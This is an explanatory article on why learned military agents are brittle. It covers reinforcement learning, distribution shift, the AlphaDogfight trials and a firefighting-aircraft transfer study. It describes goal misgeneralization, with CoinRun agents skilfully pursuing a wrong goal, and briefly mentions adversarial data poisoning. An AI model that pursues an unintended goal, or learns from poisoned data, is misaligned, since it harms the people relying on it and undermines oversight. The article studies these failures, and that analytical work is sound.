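# Why learned military agents are brittle: wrong assumptions, poor teamwork and errors in unfamiliar situations

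## What a learned military agent is and how it can fail

A learned military agent is a computer program trained by machine learning, rather than programmed with explicit rules, to observe a military situation and choose what to do. Such programs have flown fighter aircraft in tests and beaten experts in some simulated contests. They are also prone to brittleness, a large loss of performance under conditions that were absent or rare in training. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) uses the word in nearly this sense for programs that coordinate teams of firefighting aircraft, and uses "robustness" for the opposite, the ability to keep performing well under such conditions.

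An agent can win almost every fight of the kind it practised but lose half or more of them once the enemy starts jamming its sensors. This failure results from the way such agents learn.

### How an agent learns

*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) uses a small combat simulation called Atlatl, in which two sides take turns moving units over a board of water, rough ground and towns. The state is the position on the board at a given moment. An action is what a unit does on its turn. The reward is a number the simulation returns afterwards, which in Atlatl depends on kills, losses and holding towns. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers.

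Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent begins by acting roughly at random, and after each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. If flanking leads to higher reward, the agent learns to flank more often, even though nobody has explained to it what a flanking attack is. This takes a great many attempts. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, refer to millions of simulation steps, which is why they wanted a simulator that runs faster than real time.

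A learning agent also needs an opponent. An agent that practises against one fixed enemy learns to beat that enemy. In self-play, it practises against copies of itself (or alongside them, if the task is cooperative), so the opposition improves as the agent does. Centaur, an air combat agent from the European defence company Helsing, learned this way. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*, it played itself in thousands of simulations at once, for a total of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. That is about 57 years of continuous flight, but it included only the aircraft, weapons and weather that the simulator's builders had put in.

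In scripted automation, by contrast, an engineer writes the rules and the machine follows them. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, introduced a roundtable around 2020 in which Missy Cummings pointed out that the flight controls of military drones ran on rules of this sort. An engineer can read a script and find its assumptions, but scripts are hard to maintain. Goecks and colleagues recount how military planning aids since the 1980s worked well until a new weapon or tactic appeared, and then needed long and costly rework by hand, with rules piling up and interacting in ways nobody had foreseen. Learning could replace this labour with more practice by the agent, but the assumptions would no longer be written in lines that a person could read.

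An agent can also combine scripted and learned behaviours. Black and Darken built one that predicts at every step which of its behaviours would lead to the best final score. It did 62.6% better than the best single behaviour. But each prediction assumes that the enemy will keep playing in one particular way, and that assumption may stop being true.

A language model with tools is a third kind of program. It is trained on an enormous body of text to continue text, and it becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools such as a database or a radio link to drones. Its behavior comes mostly from what people wrote and much less from winning or losing fights. Unlike a dogfighting network, it can take an order in plain English and attempt a job for which nobody trained it. This kind of program overlaps with agents trained by reinforcement learning, because developers commonly add a round of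 reinforcement learning after the training on text.

### The jobs

Flying is the most visible job for learned military agents. In the AlphaDogfight trials, a simulated contest, an agent beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0. Helsing (2025) later announced that the agent Centaur had controlled a real Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea against a second Gripen flown by a human. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, reported that an agent was flying a modified F-16 in Florida. In both cases, a pilot sat in the cockpit and could take back control. DARPA's programme manager added that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

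Target recognition means deciding what an object in a camera or radar image is. Around 2020 Horowitz and colleagues found little of it in service. The Israeli firm Rafael had advertised a bomb for its deep learning, but the bomb used it only in the last stage of flight, to home in on a target that people had already chosen. A recogniser only labels objects, and something else does the manoeuvring, so it is an agent only in a limited sense. But it learns from examples and fails on unfamiliar ones much as other learned agents do.

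In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a drone swarm. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials want language models only to translate the commands, not to control the drones' behaviour.

Planning is the last and most ambitious job. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes a system whose agents continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for a commander within seconds, while people still make the decisions about targets. Goecks and colleagues went further in simulation, adapting the strategy game StarCraft II to a military scenario and training an "artificial commander" that outperformed both human players and a doctrine-based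 baseline. Black and Darken hope to see an agent that can advise military planners, but wrote in 2024 that no agent had yet generally outperformed people at wargaming.

### What training counts and what it leaves out

All the agents that learn by reinforcement have the same kind of target. Write *θ* for a situation (an opponent, a stretch of terrain, a state of the weather), *π* for a policy, and *V(π; θ)* for the total reward that the policy can expect in that situation. Training searches for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

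*J(π) = Σ P_train(θ) · V(π; θ)*

Here *P_train(θ)* is the share of training in which situation *θ* occurs, and the sum is over all situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls this the maximum expected value objective and treats it as standard.

Each situation counts toward an agent's training score in proportion to how often it occurs in training, so a situation that never occurs has no effect on the score. Two policies that act alike in every training situation get the same score even if they act in opposite ways everywhere else, and the score provides no basis for selecting the more sensible one. In situations missing from training, the agent's behavior depends on how its network happens to generalize from what it learned. Situations also occur with different frequencies in use than in training, a difference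 researchers call distribution shift.

Suppose an aircraft can use either of two tactics. Tactic A wins 90% of ordinary fights but only 10% of fights in which the enemy jams the aircraft's sensors. Tactic B wins 80% of ordinary fights and 70% of jammed ones. If a share *p* of fights is jammed, A wins 0.9 − 0.8*p* of all fights and B wins 0.8 − 0.1*p*.

| Share of fights with jamming | Tactic A wins | Tactic B wins |
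|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| 5% (in training) | 86% | 79.5% |
| One in seven | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 50% (in use) | 50% | 75% |
| All | 10% | 70% |

When 5% of training fights are jammed, tactic A is clearly better, so training picks it. If half the fights in a real war are jammed, the agent wins 50% of its fights, while the rejected tactic would have won 75%. Training correctly found the better tactic for the fights it had, but too few of them were jammed. The two tactics do equally well when one fight in seven is jammed, so the right choice depends on how often the enemy will jam, which nobody knows in advance.

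A neural network can use tactic A in clear conditions and B under jamming, winning 90% of clear fights and 70% of jammed ones, if it can tell when it is being jammed. How much this improves its results in training depends on how common jamming is. With jamming in 5% of fights, the switching policy wins 89% overall, three percentage points more than A alone. With jamming in one fight out of a thousand, the gain shrinks to 0.06 points, and if training stops at "good enough", the network may never learn to switch.

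Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that handles important situations badly can still pass as nearly optimal if those situations are rare enough in training. When rewards run from 0 to 1, it is enough that the situations' share of training is no larger than the small gap allowed between the policy's score and the best possible score.

They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a given situation. Tactic A's worst regret is 60 points, under jamming, where it wins 10% of fights and B wins 70%. B's worst regret is 10 points, in ordinary fights, where it wins 80% and A wins 90%. This rule selects B whatever the mix of situations, although B's win rate in the training mix is 6.5 points lower than A's. The theoretical guarantee covers only situations that the simulator can produce,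 and it holds only if the reward is right in them.

### Three weaknesses

**An agent can hold to assumptions that no longer fit.** Something that was always true in training stops being true, but the agent keeps behaving as before. Someone who has just moved house makes the same mistake when they reach, out of habit, for the light switch where it was in the old house.

The classic demonstration comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must pass deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A generator produces unlimited new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then moved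 it to random spots. The agents avoided the obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Fetching the coin and running to the right had always earned the same reward during training, so nothing had favoured the goal the designers intended.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The second network used in this type of training, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was standing at the wall, and the sight of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals, one to run right and the other to reach the wall.

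The score alone would have hidden much of this. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50% because many coins lie on the way.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. It may get stuck or crash, or it may keep all its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters for weapons because an aircraft that flounders is a hazard to whatever is near it, but one that flies expertly to where the targets used to be is a greater hazard.

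In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels largely removed the fault, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough. The share needed varies by task. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran similar tests in small mazes, ordinary training kept failing in two tasks until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, while in a third task 1% was enough. Training to minimize the worst-case regret usually worked with smaller shares, but in one task a version of it did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how high a score was possible. All of these fixes require someone to think of moving the coin, or a generator that can move it. Results from a toy game can't show how often military agents have this fault, but they do prove that a capable agent trained with a correct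 reward can have it.

**Cooperating badly with unfamiliar partners.** An agent that has trained only with copies of itself picks up arbitrary conventions that help its team but confuse a stranger. Similarly, when two people lift a sofa, they can lift on "three" or just after it, but the sofa tips if they choose differently. In the sum above, the partner is part of the situation, so partners who never appeared in training have a share of zero. DARPA wants human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, so its agents will have to work with people rather than copies of themselves.

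**Learning too slowly, or with too many losses, in unfamiliar situations.** A person can work out an unfamiliar shower in a few tries because they already know how taps work. A reinforcement learning agent has no such knowledge unless someone supplies it. Black and Darken note that traditional reinforcement learning must master hundreds or thousands of small tasks separately and from scratch. In a simulator, this takes computing time. In the field, the first few hundred errors would destroy aircraft and kill people, and the enemy would not give the agent time to finish learning. Engineers can freeze the policy before use, but then the agent does not learn from the new situation at all.

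### Why war makes it worse

Little of a learned military agent's experience is likely to be real. A company that builds self-driving cars can record millions of kilometres of ordinary traffic, but fights between modern air forces are rare and seldom produce the thousands of records of sensor readings, actions and outcomes that a learning program needs. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts by AI agents in eight flights, which is respectable as a test but little experience compared with Centaur's half a million simulated hours.

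So a simulator has to stand in for the war, and it matches real war only loosely. Goecks and colleagues could not find a simulator that met all their needs, among them speed, realistic combat and conditions that vary from run to run, so they adapted a commercial game. They also cite Walsh and colleagues, who compared ten games with ten military command processes. Their main conclusion was that real tasks differ from the games at which AI has excelled, mostly because games have fixed rules that agents exploit.

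Secrecy further limits the available data. The agents in Lockheed Martin's flights used classified infrared feeds, after earlier tests on simulated target data. Outsiders cannot check an agent against such data, and Horowitz and colleagues note that states may hesitate to share sensitive data even with allies. Data on an adversary are even scarcer, since an air force with a new way of jamming has good reason not to use it before a war.

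Unlike a self-driving car, a military agent also faces an enemy who can exploit its weaknesses. In the example of the two tactics, the opponent chooses the share of fights that are jammed, so it cannot be reliably estimated from past exercises. If he learns that the agent uses tactic A, he will jam every fight he can, and A's win rate will fall towards 10%. He can also interfere with training. Horowitz and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which an adversary slips bad examples into the data from which a system learns. Self-play helps against a clever opponent because the agent has faced thousands of versions of one, but those were all simulated, and none could use a jammer that the simulator's builders had never heard of.

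## Simulated dogfights and the move to real aircraft

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019–2020 are the best-known contest between a learned agent and a military expert. DARPA ran them ahead of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that aims to automate close air combat and build pilots' trust in the automation. Eight teams had less than a year to train agents for simulated dogfights, close-range fights in which each aircraft tries to point its gun at the other. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the winner, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. DARPA and several companies have since put such agents into real aircraft, where some of the conditions that made the win possible no longer hold.

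### The contest

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the account by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and hosted the fights. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents that the laboratory supplied. The easiest, Zombie, flew straight and level and did not react. A harder one chose its responses from a script, and the hardest had learned by self-play.

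The teams improved quickly. Heron developer Ben Bell recalled in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) that a week before the first trial, Heron's agents were "not very good at flying at all". By January the leading agents' flying resembled the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn. Each match in the knockout rounds of August 2020 had 20 fights. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final.

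Pope, Ide and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the agent they built for Lockheed. A fight lasted at most 300 simulated seconds. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of the line of its nose. The damage per second at a distance of *d* feet was:

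*D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500*

At 2,500 feet this comes to 0.2 per second and at 1,000 feet to 0.8, so getting close was an advantage. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

### How the agents trained

An agent that acts at random will almost never point its nose within one degree of an enemy, so at first it would earn no reward and have nothing to learn from. DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent, but the agent may learn to collect them in ways the designers didn't intend. A curriculum starts the agent on easier versions of the task and makes them harder as it improves.

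The laboratory trained its own best agent by combining a curriculum with self-play. The newest version fought saved older versions, and faced the more skilled ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy of it was added to the saved opponents and the task became a step closer to the real contest.

Lockheed relied more on shaping. Its agent had three flying policies and a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get behind the opponent, where it could not be shot at. The other two took shots from any direction, one more aggressively than the other. Pope and colleagues trained the agent against 30 different opponents as well as against itself, and the flying policies took up to a month to reach their best performance.

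Heron trained its agent, Falco, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Bell credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met. The article describes Falco's experience as equivalent to 30 years of flying, but also as billions of dogfights. Both can't be right, because 30 years contain just under a billion seconds. The billions are probably single moments of flight, since Heron also spoke of at least 4 billion "training examples".

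A shortcut in training seems to have hurt Lockheed's agent badly in the final. Fights often ended soon after the first hit, which left little shooting to learn from, so Pope and colleagues gave both aircraft ten times the normal health while training the two shooting policies. No single exchange could then decide a fight, so it made sense for an aircraft to protect its position for the next one. In the final, health was back to normal and the first exchange usually decided the fight. Lockheed's agent still broke off its attack inside about 800 feet to set up for a later pass, while Falco kept attacking. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, and it often lost to an opponent with only a little health left.

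According to the damage formula, an agent that turns away at 800 feet loses the damage it could have done between 800 and 500 feet. That is about 23% of the total for a head-on pass, if the two aircraft close at a steady speed and the agent keeps its aim throughout. Pope and colleagues only suspect that the extra health caused the agent to turn away. The agent couldn't see how much health its opponent had left, so it couldn't tell that it was about to win. If they are right, this is a clear case of an agent acting on an assumption that no longer fits, even though neither the aircraft nor the simulator had changed.

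### Five fights against a pilot

The pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew with replica controls and a virtual reality headset. The laboratory had designed the headset's display to match the information the agent received. The five fights began at different altitudes, with neither side at an advantage.

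Falco won most of the fights at the merge, the moment when two aircraft flying towards each other pass. It pointed its nose at the oncoming F-16 and damaged it before they passed. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to fly, manoeuvring for a better position later in the fight, but he rarely lasted that long.

Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, gives the score as 15–0 without explaining it. DARPA and the laboratory both give 5–0, and the laboratory describes five fights, so 5–0 is the score to use. Pope and colleagues report that all four finalists had the chance to fly a series of five against the pilot, and that Lockheed's agent also won 5–0. Scharre's figure may combine three 5–0 wins, but this is only a guess, and he credits Heron's agent alone with the win.

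Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win all five about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The score alone therefore can't rule out a modest advantage, but a large one is more likely given how quickly most of the fights ended and Lockheed's separate sweep.

Verdict reported that after four losses Banger said the "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" and that he would try something different. In the fifth fight he manoeuvred aggressively out of plane, climbing or diving instead of turning in the same plane as his opponent, and this got him through the early merges. He also took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible because earlier versions of Heron's agent had flown through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had spent the last months of training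 on this fault, and Falco stayed above the hard deck and won again.

The pilot survived longer in the fifth fight, but this does not show that he was working out how to beat Falco and only needed more time. He could learn from one fight to the next, while the rules of the event kept Falco's policy fixed. However, he still lost, he had changed several things at once, and surviving longer in a single fight could be luck. To show that he had found a weakness, he would have had to repeat the tactic and do better with it, but the match ended after that fight.

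The fight is also modest evidence in Falco's favour, since Falco coped with a new tactic aimed at an old weakness. It did so because Heron had already found that weakness and removed it through training. The fight therefore doesn't show how Falco would have done against a tactic that exploited a fault its developers had missed.

### What the win depended on

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, praised the agent's skill "in this limited environment" and told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Most of the caveats concern tactics that worked because of specific features of the simulator.

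| Feature of the simulator | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| The agent always knew exactly where its opponent was and how he was moving | Aiming within one degree during a head-on pass |
| Both sides flew the same model of F-16 | Judging from self-play which side would win a turning contest |
| There was only one opponent | Committing everything to one target, with no wingman to take advantage |
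| The only weapon was a gun | Getting within 3,000 feet without first surviving missiles |
| A cone did the damage, with no trigger and no bullets | Hitting a target by pointing at it |
| A collision or near miss carried no penalty | Keeping the nose on an oncoming aircraft until the last moment |

Exact knowledge of the opponent probably mattered most. At 3,000 feet, one degree covers about 52 feet to either side, roughly the length of an F-16, and at 1,000 feet it covers about 17 feet. If a real sensor misplaced the enemy by more than that, an agent that relied on it would miss and do no damage. Falco never faced such errors because it had perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues themselves call "unrealistic".

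The missing trigger also helped, though it mattered less. Bell told Aviation Week that data on when to pull a trigger are "really sparse", and the cone spared his team that problem. A real gun's shells also take time to arrive, so an agent would have to aim at where the target is about to be.

The lack of a penalty for collisions has caused more argument. American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot when nearly head-on. Javorsek said both aircraft in the final match routinely broke these limits. Banger thought the rules had given him habits the agent could exploit, since he was not comfortable flying straight at another aircraft.

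These rules exist to keep people alive in training and would not apply in a war, so the agent did not cheat. But a real collision destroys both aircraft, and the simulation rules that Pope and colleagues list include only two ways to lose, gunfire and the hard deck. An agent that trains under such rules has no reason to learn how much risk of collision a head-on pass is worth. A commander might accept that risk for a cheap drone and refuse it for a crewed fighter, but someone would have to include the value of each aircraft in the reward.

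The simulator also simplified the fight in Banger's favour. Hard turns in a real aircraft press a pilot into his seat with several times his own weight, and he felt none of this. He would lose that advantage in a real fight, because an aircraft with no one on board doesn't have this problem. But he also had to fly without the feel of a real aircraft, which pilots rely on.

### What the agents do better

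The first argument for these agents is their precision. Justin Mock, a commentator at the trials, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability". Heron attributed this partly to Falco's smoother flying, which came from adjusting its controls about ten times a second, while many competitors adjusted theirs 50 times a second. When Falco and another agent flew at each other head-on, the other agent's nose kept slipping out of the one-degree cone for fractions of a second, during which only Falco did damage.

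Scharre points out that nobody programmed Falco to use its main tactic, the nearly head-on or "high-aspect" gunshot. Pilots had little practice against such shots because their own training forbids them. He argues that fighting differently from people is an advantage in itself. Banger's experience supports this, because his standard tactics were suited to human opponents and Falco did not fight like one. Banger said that in combat he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy".

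Scharre also draws wider evidence from games. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the battle game Dota 2, countered attacks faster than people could react, even though its developers had built in a delay of 200 milliseconds to match human reflexes. The agents timed joint attacks to do exactly the damage required. They also kept track of the whole map, while a human player has to look at one part at a time. After losing to AlphaStar, an agent for StarCraft II, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised how much his own game relied on forcing mistakes, an approach that doesn't work against an opponent that rarely makes careless ones.

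Some of these advantages look unfair in a game, and programmers often slow their agents down to make the contest more interesting. Nobody would do that in a war, and gun fights are mostly about aiming, so the complaint that Falco won merely by aiming better is weak.

The same games also show how narrow such skill can be. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but it played a restricted version of Dota 2 that excluded some characters and actions. Whenever the game's publisher added a character, an item or a map, the researchers had to modify the network, a process they called "surgery", because the agents often struggled with even modest changes and training a new network from scratch would have cost too much. In one match the audience picked a poor set of characters for the agents, which kept using their familiar tactics even though these didn't suit the team. The poker program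 Libratus also had gaps. Its human opponents sometimes steered the game into positions it had not worked out, and its developers filled those gaps overnight.

Scharre considers this brittleness a serious problem for war, where nobody limits what the enemy may do. A military can't count on having a quiet night to fix its agents. He also concedes that the methods behind these game agents wouldn't carry over directly to combat, so the games are better evidence of what kinds of strengths and weaknesses to expect than of how large they will be. AlphaDogfight was closer to the real task and clearly showed the agents' precision, but it hardly tested how well they cope with change.

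### From the simulator to real aircraft

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and how it performs on real equipment. Pope and colleagues encountered a similar problem while still working in simulation. When they moved their agent to computers with a different type of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so these errors accumulated and sometimes reversed the result of a fight. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. They solved the problem by training the agent with its observations cut off after six decimal places and its control movements after two.

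Real flight differs greatly from simulation because the air is gusty, sensor readings are noisy and late, and no two airframes fly exactly alike. To prepare for this, Pope and colleagues planned to give their agent incomplete and estimated information about its opponent, train it on models of other aircraft and use domain randomization. Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical properties from one practice run to the next so that the agent can't depend on any one setting. Training on several aircraft models also relates to the separate problem of moving a finished policy to an aircraft it has never flown. Like randomly placing the coin in CoinRun, domain randomization helps only with variations that somebody thought to include.

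DARPA planned the move from simulation to real aircraft in steps. *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) describes a first phase with small propeller and jet drones, then two 16-month phases on larger aircraft. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone", Javorsek told Fortune.

The programme ended with flights of full-sized aircraft, as Pope and colleagues note. In April 2024, DARPA and the US Air Force announced that learned agents had flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. Reaching that point took 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The announcement didn't separate repairs to the agents from changes to the software around them, so the line count is only a rough indication of the gap between simulation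 and real flight.

The test team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closest they got, the flights never repeated the last part of Falco's head-on attack, where it could do the most damage per second. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off but, according to the announcement, never needed to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won. The flights therefore show that a learned agent can fly a real fighter in a close fight under supervision, but not how much of the advantage seen in simulation remained.

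Chinese military researchers claim that their agent beat a human in a real dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. The human flew his aircraft from the ground, so he lacked the view and feel that a pilot on board would have. The result supports the idea that learned dogfighting can work outside a simulator, but it is weak evidence about crewed fighter jets.

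Newer programmes have dropped more of the assumptions in the table. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, the successor to Air Combat Evolution, aims at fights between several aircraft that are too far apart to see each other. These fights depend on radar and missiles instead of guns. Helsing's agent Centaur also worked at these distances when it flew the Gripen E in 2025, but it prompted the pilot to fire instead of firing itself. Lockheed's 27 intercepts used a real infrared sensor, so they better test whether an agent can manage without perfect information. But an intercept only requires the agent to reach a target, and a target that doesn't fight back is a much easier opponent than Banger.

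Developers still test fights between larger groups mostly in simulators. Lockheed Martin (2026) held its first "AI Fight Club" in May 2026, with four virtual aircraft on each side and agents from two outside companies. The organisers looked at whether the agents could carry out a mission with few losses, a more realistic aim than shooting down one opponent.

The largest planned use is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) puts the goal at more than a thousand jets and describes their decision-making as closely related to reinforcement learning with several agents. This does not mean that learned policies will control the jets, because an autonomous aircraft can run mostly on scripts.

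### What published agents still assume

Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies from 2019 to 2025, all run in simulators. Twelve trained only a single aircraft. According to their table, 11 of the studies use no radar at all, including the one on Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent, and three more give the agent only a simplified, partial view of its surroundings. Even in several studies of missile combat, the agent always knows where the enemy is and uses radar only to lock on and guide the missile.

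A few studies have trained agents with less complete information. Bae and colleagues gave their agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grew with distance, and a network that could remember earlier readings. Kong and colleagues limited radar to about 20 nautical miles and let teammates communicate only within 6,000 feet of each other. Such limits force an agent to learn what to do when it loses sight of the enemy, which Falco never had to learn.

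Most other studies of teams assume that messages between aircraft always, or nearly always, arrive. Pierron and Lahire note that real links drop out, suffer interference or are deliberately kept silent. An enemy with a jammer will target these links, which gives him an obvious way to break up a team that has learned to rely on constant messages. Several researchers whose work they survey say this still has to be tested.

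Simulated dogfights are often symmetric, with equal numbers of the same aircraft on both sides. This makes self-play simple, because one policy can fly for either side, and it makes a win easy to interpret. But it also leaves out much of what a pilot has to judge. Attacking is usually reasonable in an even fight, but a pilot who is outnumbered or in a slower aircraft may do best to leave. An agent trained only in even fights has had little chance to learn when to do that.

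Researchers have practical reasons for these simplifications. A detailed flight model is slow to run, and adding aircraft and sensors makes it slower. Bae and colleagues needed 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent. The true performance of military radars is also usually classified. Researchers published the code for only six of the 22 studies, which makes it hard for others to check whether an agent's success depends on a quirk of its simulator.

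Pierron and Lahire chose representative studies and could only survey published work. Lahire works for Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter, and companies like his may well have better sensor models and stronger agents than those in the open literature. Outsiders cannot test those agents against a jammer, a second opponent or a faster aircraft.

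## Moving a trained agent to a new scenario or aircraft

Researchers can test how an agent copes with change by training it, freezing its policy, changing one thing and measuring how much its performance drops. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya and colleagues at Virginia Tech did this with a program that coordinates aircraft fighting wildfires. They changed only the scenario and kept the aircraft and their tactics the same.

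This is a civilian proof of concept, run entirely in simulation. The program has perfect and immediate information, every aircraft obeys its orders, and the fleet is fighting a fire, so no enemy is exploiting its weaknesses. Because the test leaves out the difficulties that a war would add, any brittleness in it comes from the change of scenario alone.

### A test with firefighting aircraft

The fleet has five seaplanes and five small electric aircraft that take off vertically. The seaplanes carry more water but need a long stretch of open water to refill, while the electric aircraft can use a pond. A fire starts at a random point in a 4-square-kilometre zone on a map 10 kilometres across. Every 10 simulated minutes, the learned policy, called the coordinator, gives each aircraft a tactic. The mission ends when the fleet contains the fire, the fire crosses the edge of the map, or 24 hours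 have passed.

The state is a list of 69 numbers, including the weather, the shape of the fire, its distance from towns and water, the position of each aircraft and a label for the scenario. An action assigns one of 17 valid tactics, each of which combines what to protect, how to follow the fire there and how to drop the water. Each aircraft then picks its own exact target.

The reward comes from a score called the measure of effectiveness, or MoE:

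*MoE = 1 − ¼ (A + C + E + L) − B*

Here *A*, *C*, *E* and *L* are the burnt area, financial cost, emissions and lives lost, each as a share of the worst possible in that scenario. *B* is 1 if the fire spreads beyond the map and 0 otherwise. After each decision, the coordinator's reward is the change in MoE since the previous decision.

Training used two scenarios. Palisades recreates the Californian town that burned in January 2025 and is easy, since even random tactics contain most of its fires. Pyrenees is a fictional scenario set near a mountain town, and most of its fires escape whatever the fleet does. One coordinator trained on 150,000 Palisades fires, another on 150,000 Pyrenees fires, and a third on a mix of 150,000 fires from both.

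Çetinkaya and colleagues then froze the policies and ran them and two baselines on the same 1,000 fires in each scenario. One baseline picked tactics at random. The other was a fixed rule that sent the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect towns. They also tested the policies and baselines on Salamis, a Greek island that no coordinator had trained on. The table gives the mean MoE and, where the paper lists it, the share of fires contained.

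| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 (98.1%) | −0.113 (6.2%) | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 (95.5%) | 0.017 (15.5%) | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 (87.4%) | −0.088 (7.5%) | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 (87.9%) | −0.122 (5.5%) | 0.420 |

These averages obscure differences in how often fires escape. An escaped fire lowers the score by a full point, so most missions score either close to 1 or below 0. In Palisades, the coordinator that averaged 0.972 let 1.9% of fires escape, while the one that averaged 0.943 let 4.5% escape, more than twice as many. Successful missions looked much alike under every policy, and the better coordinators scored higher because fewer of their missions failed. The paper's text reports the difference between the two Palisades coordinators as not significant,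 but its table of statistical tests gives a p-value of 0.0012, so the difference is probably real.

### Why the transfer worked in only one direction

The coordinator trained on Palisades did very well there, but in Pyrenees it did no better than random tactics and worse than the fixed rule. In Salamis, its average was below both baselines. The coordinator trained on Pyrenees lost a little performance in Palisades but still clearly beat both baselines there and in Salamis.

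Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that a forgiving scenario puts little pressure on a coordinator to learn good tactics, because most fires go out anyway. Similarly, in the earlier example of two tactics, jamming was too rare in training to affect the choice. However, their figures only partly fit this explanation. Training raised the share of fires contained by about ten percentage points over random tactics in both scenarios, so by this rough measure tactics decided the outcome of about as many fires in Palisades as in Pyrenees. The figures better fit the other half of their explanation, which is that tactics that contain a hard fire usually contain an easy one too, but tactics that contain an easy fire often fail on a hard one.

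These results do not establish that training on the hardest scenario is always best. The two scenarios also differ in terrain, vegetation and wind direction, and the paper describes only one training run for each coordinator. The statistical tests therefore account for chance variation in the fires but not in the training. A military would also have to know in advance which of its scenarios was hardest.

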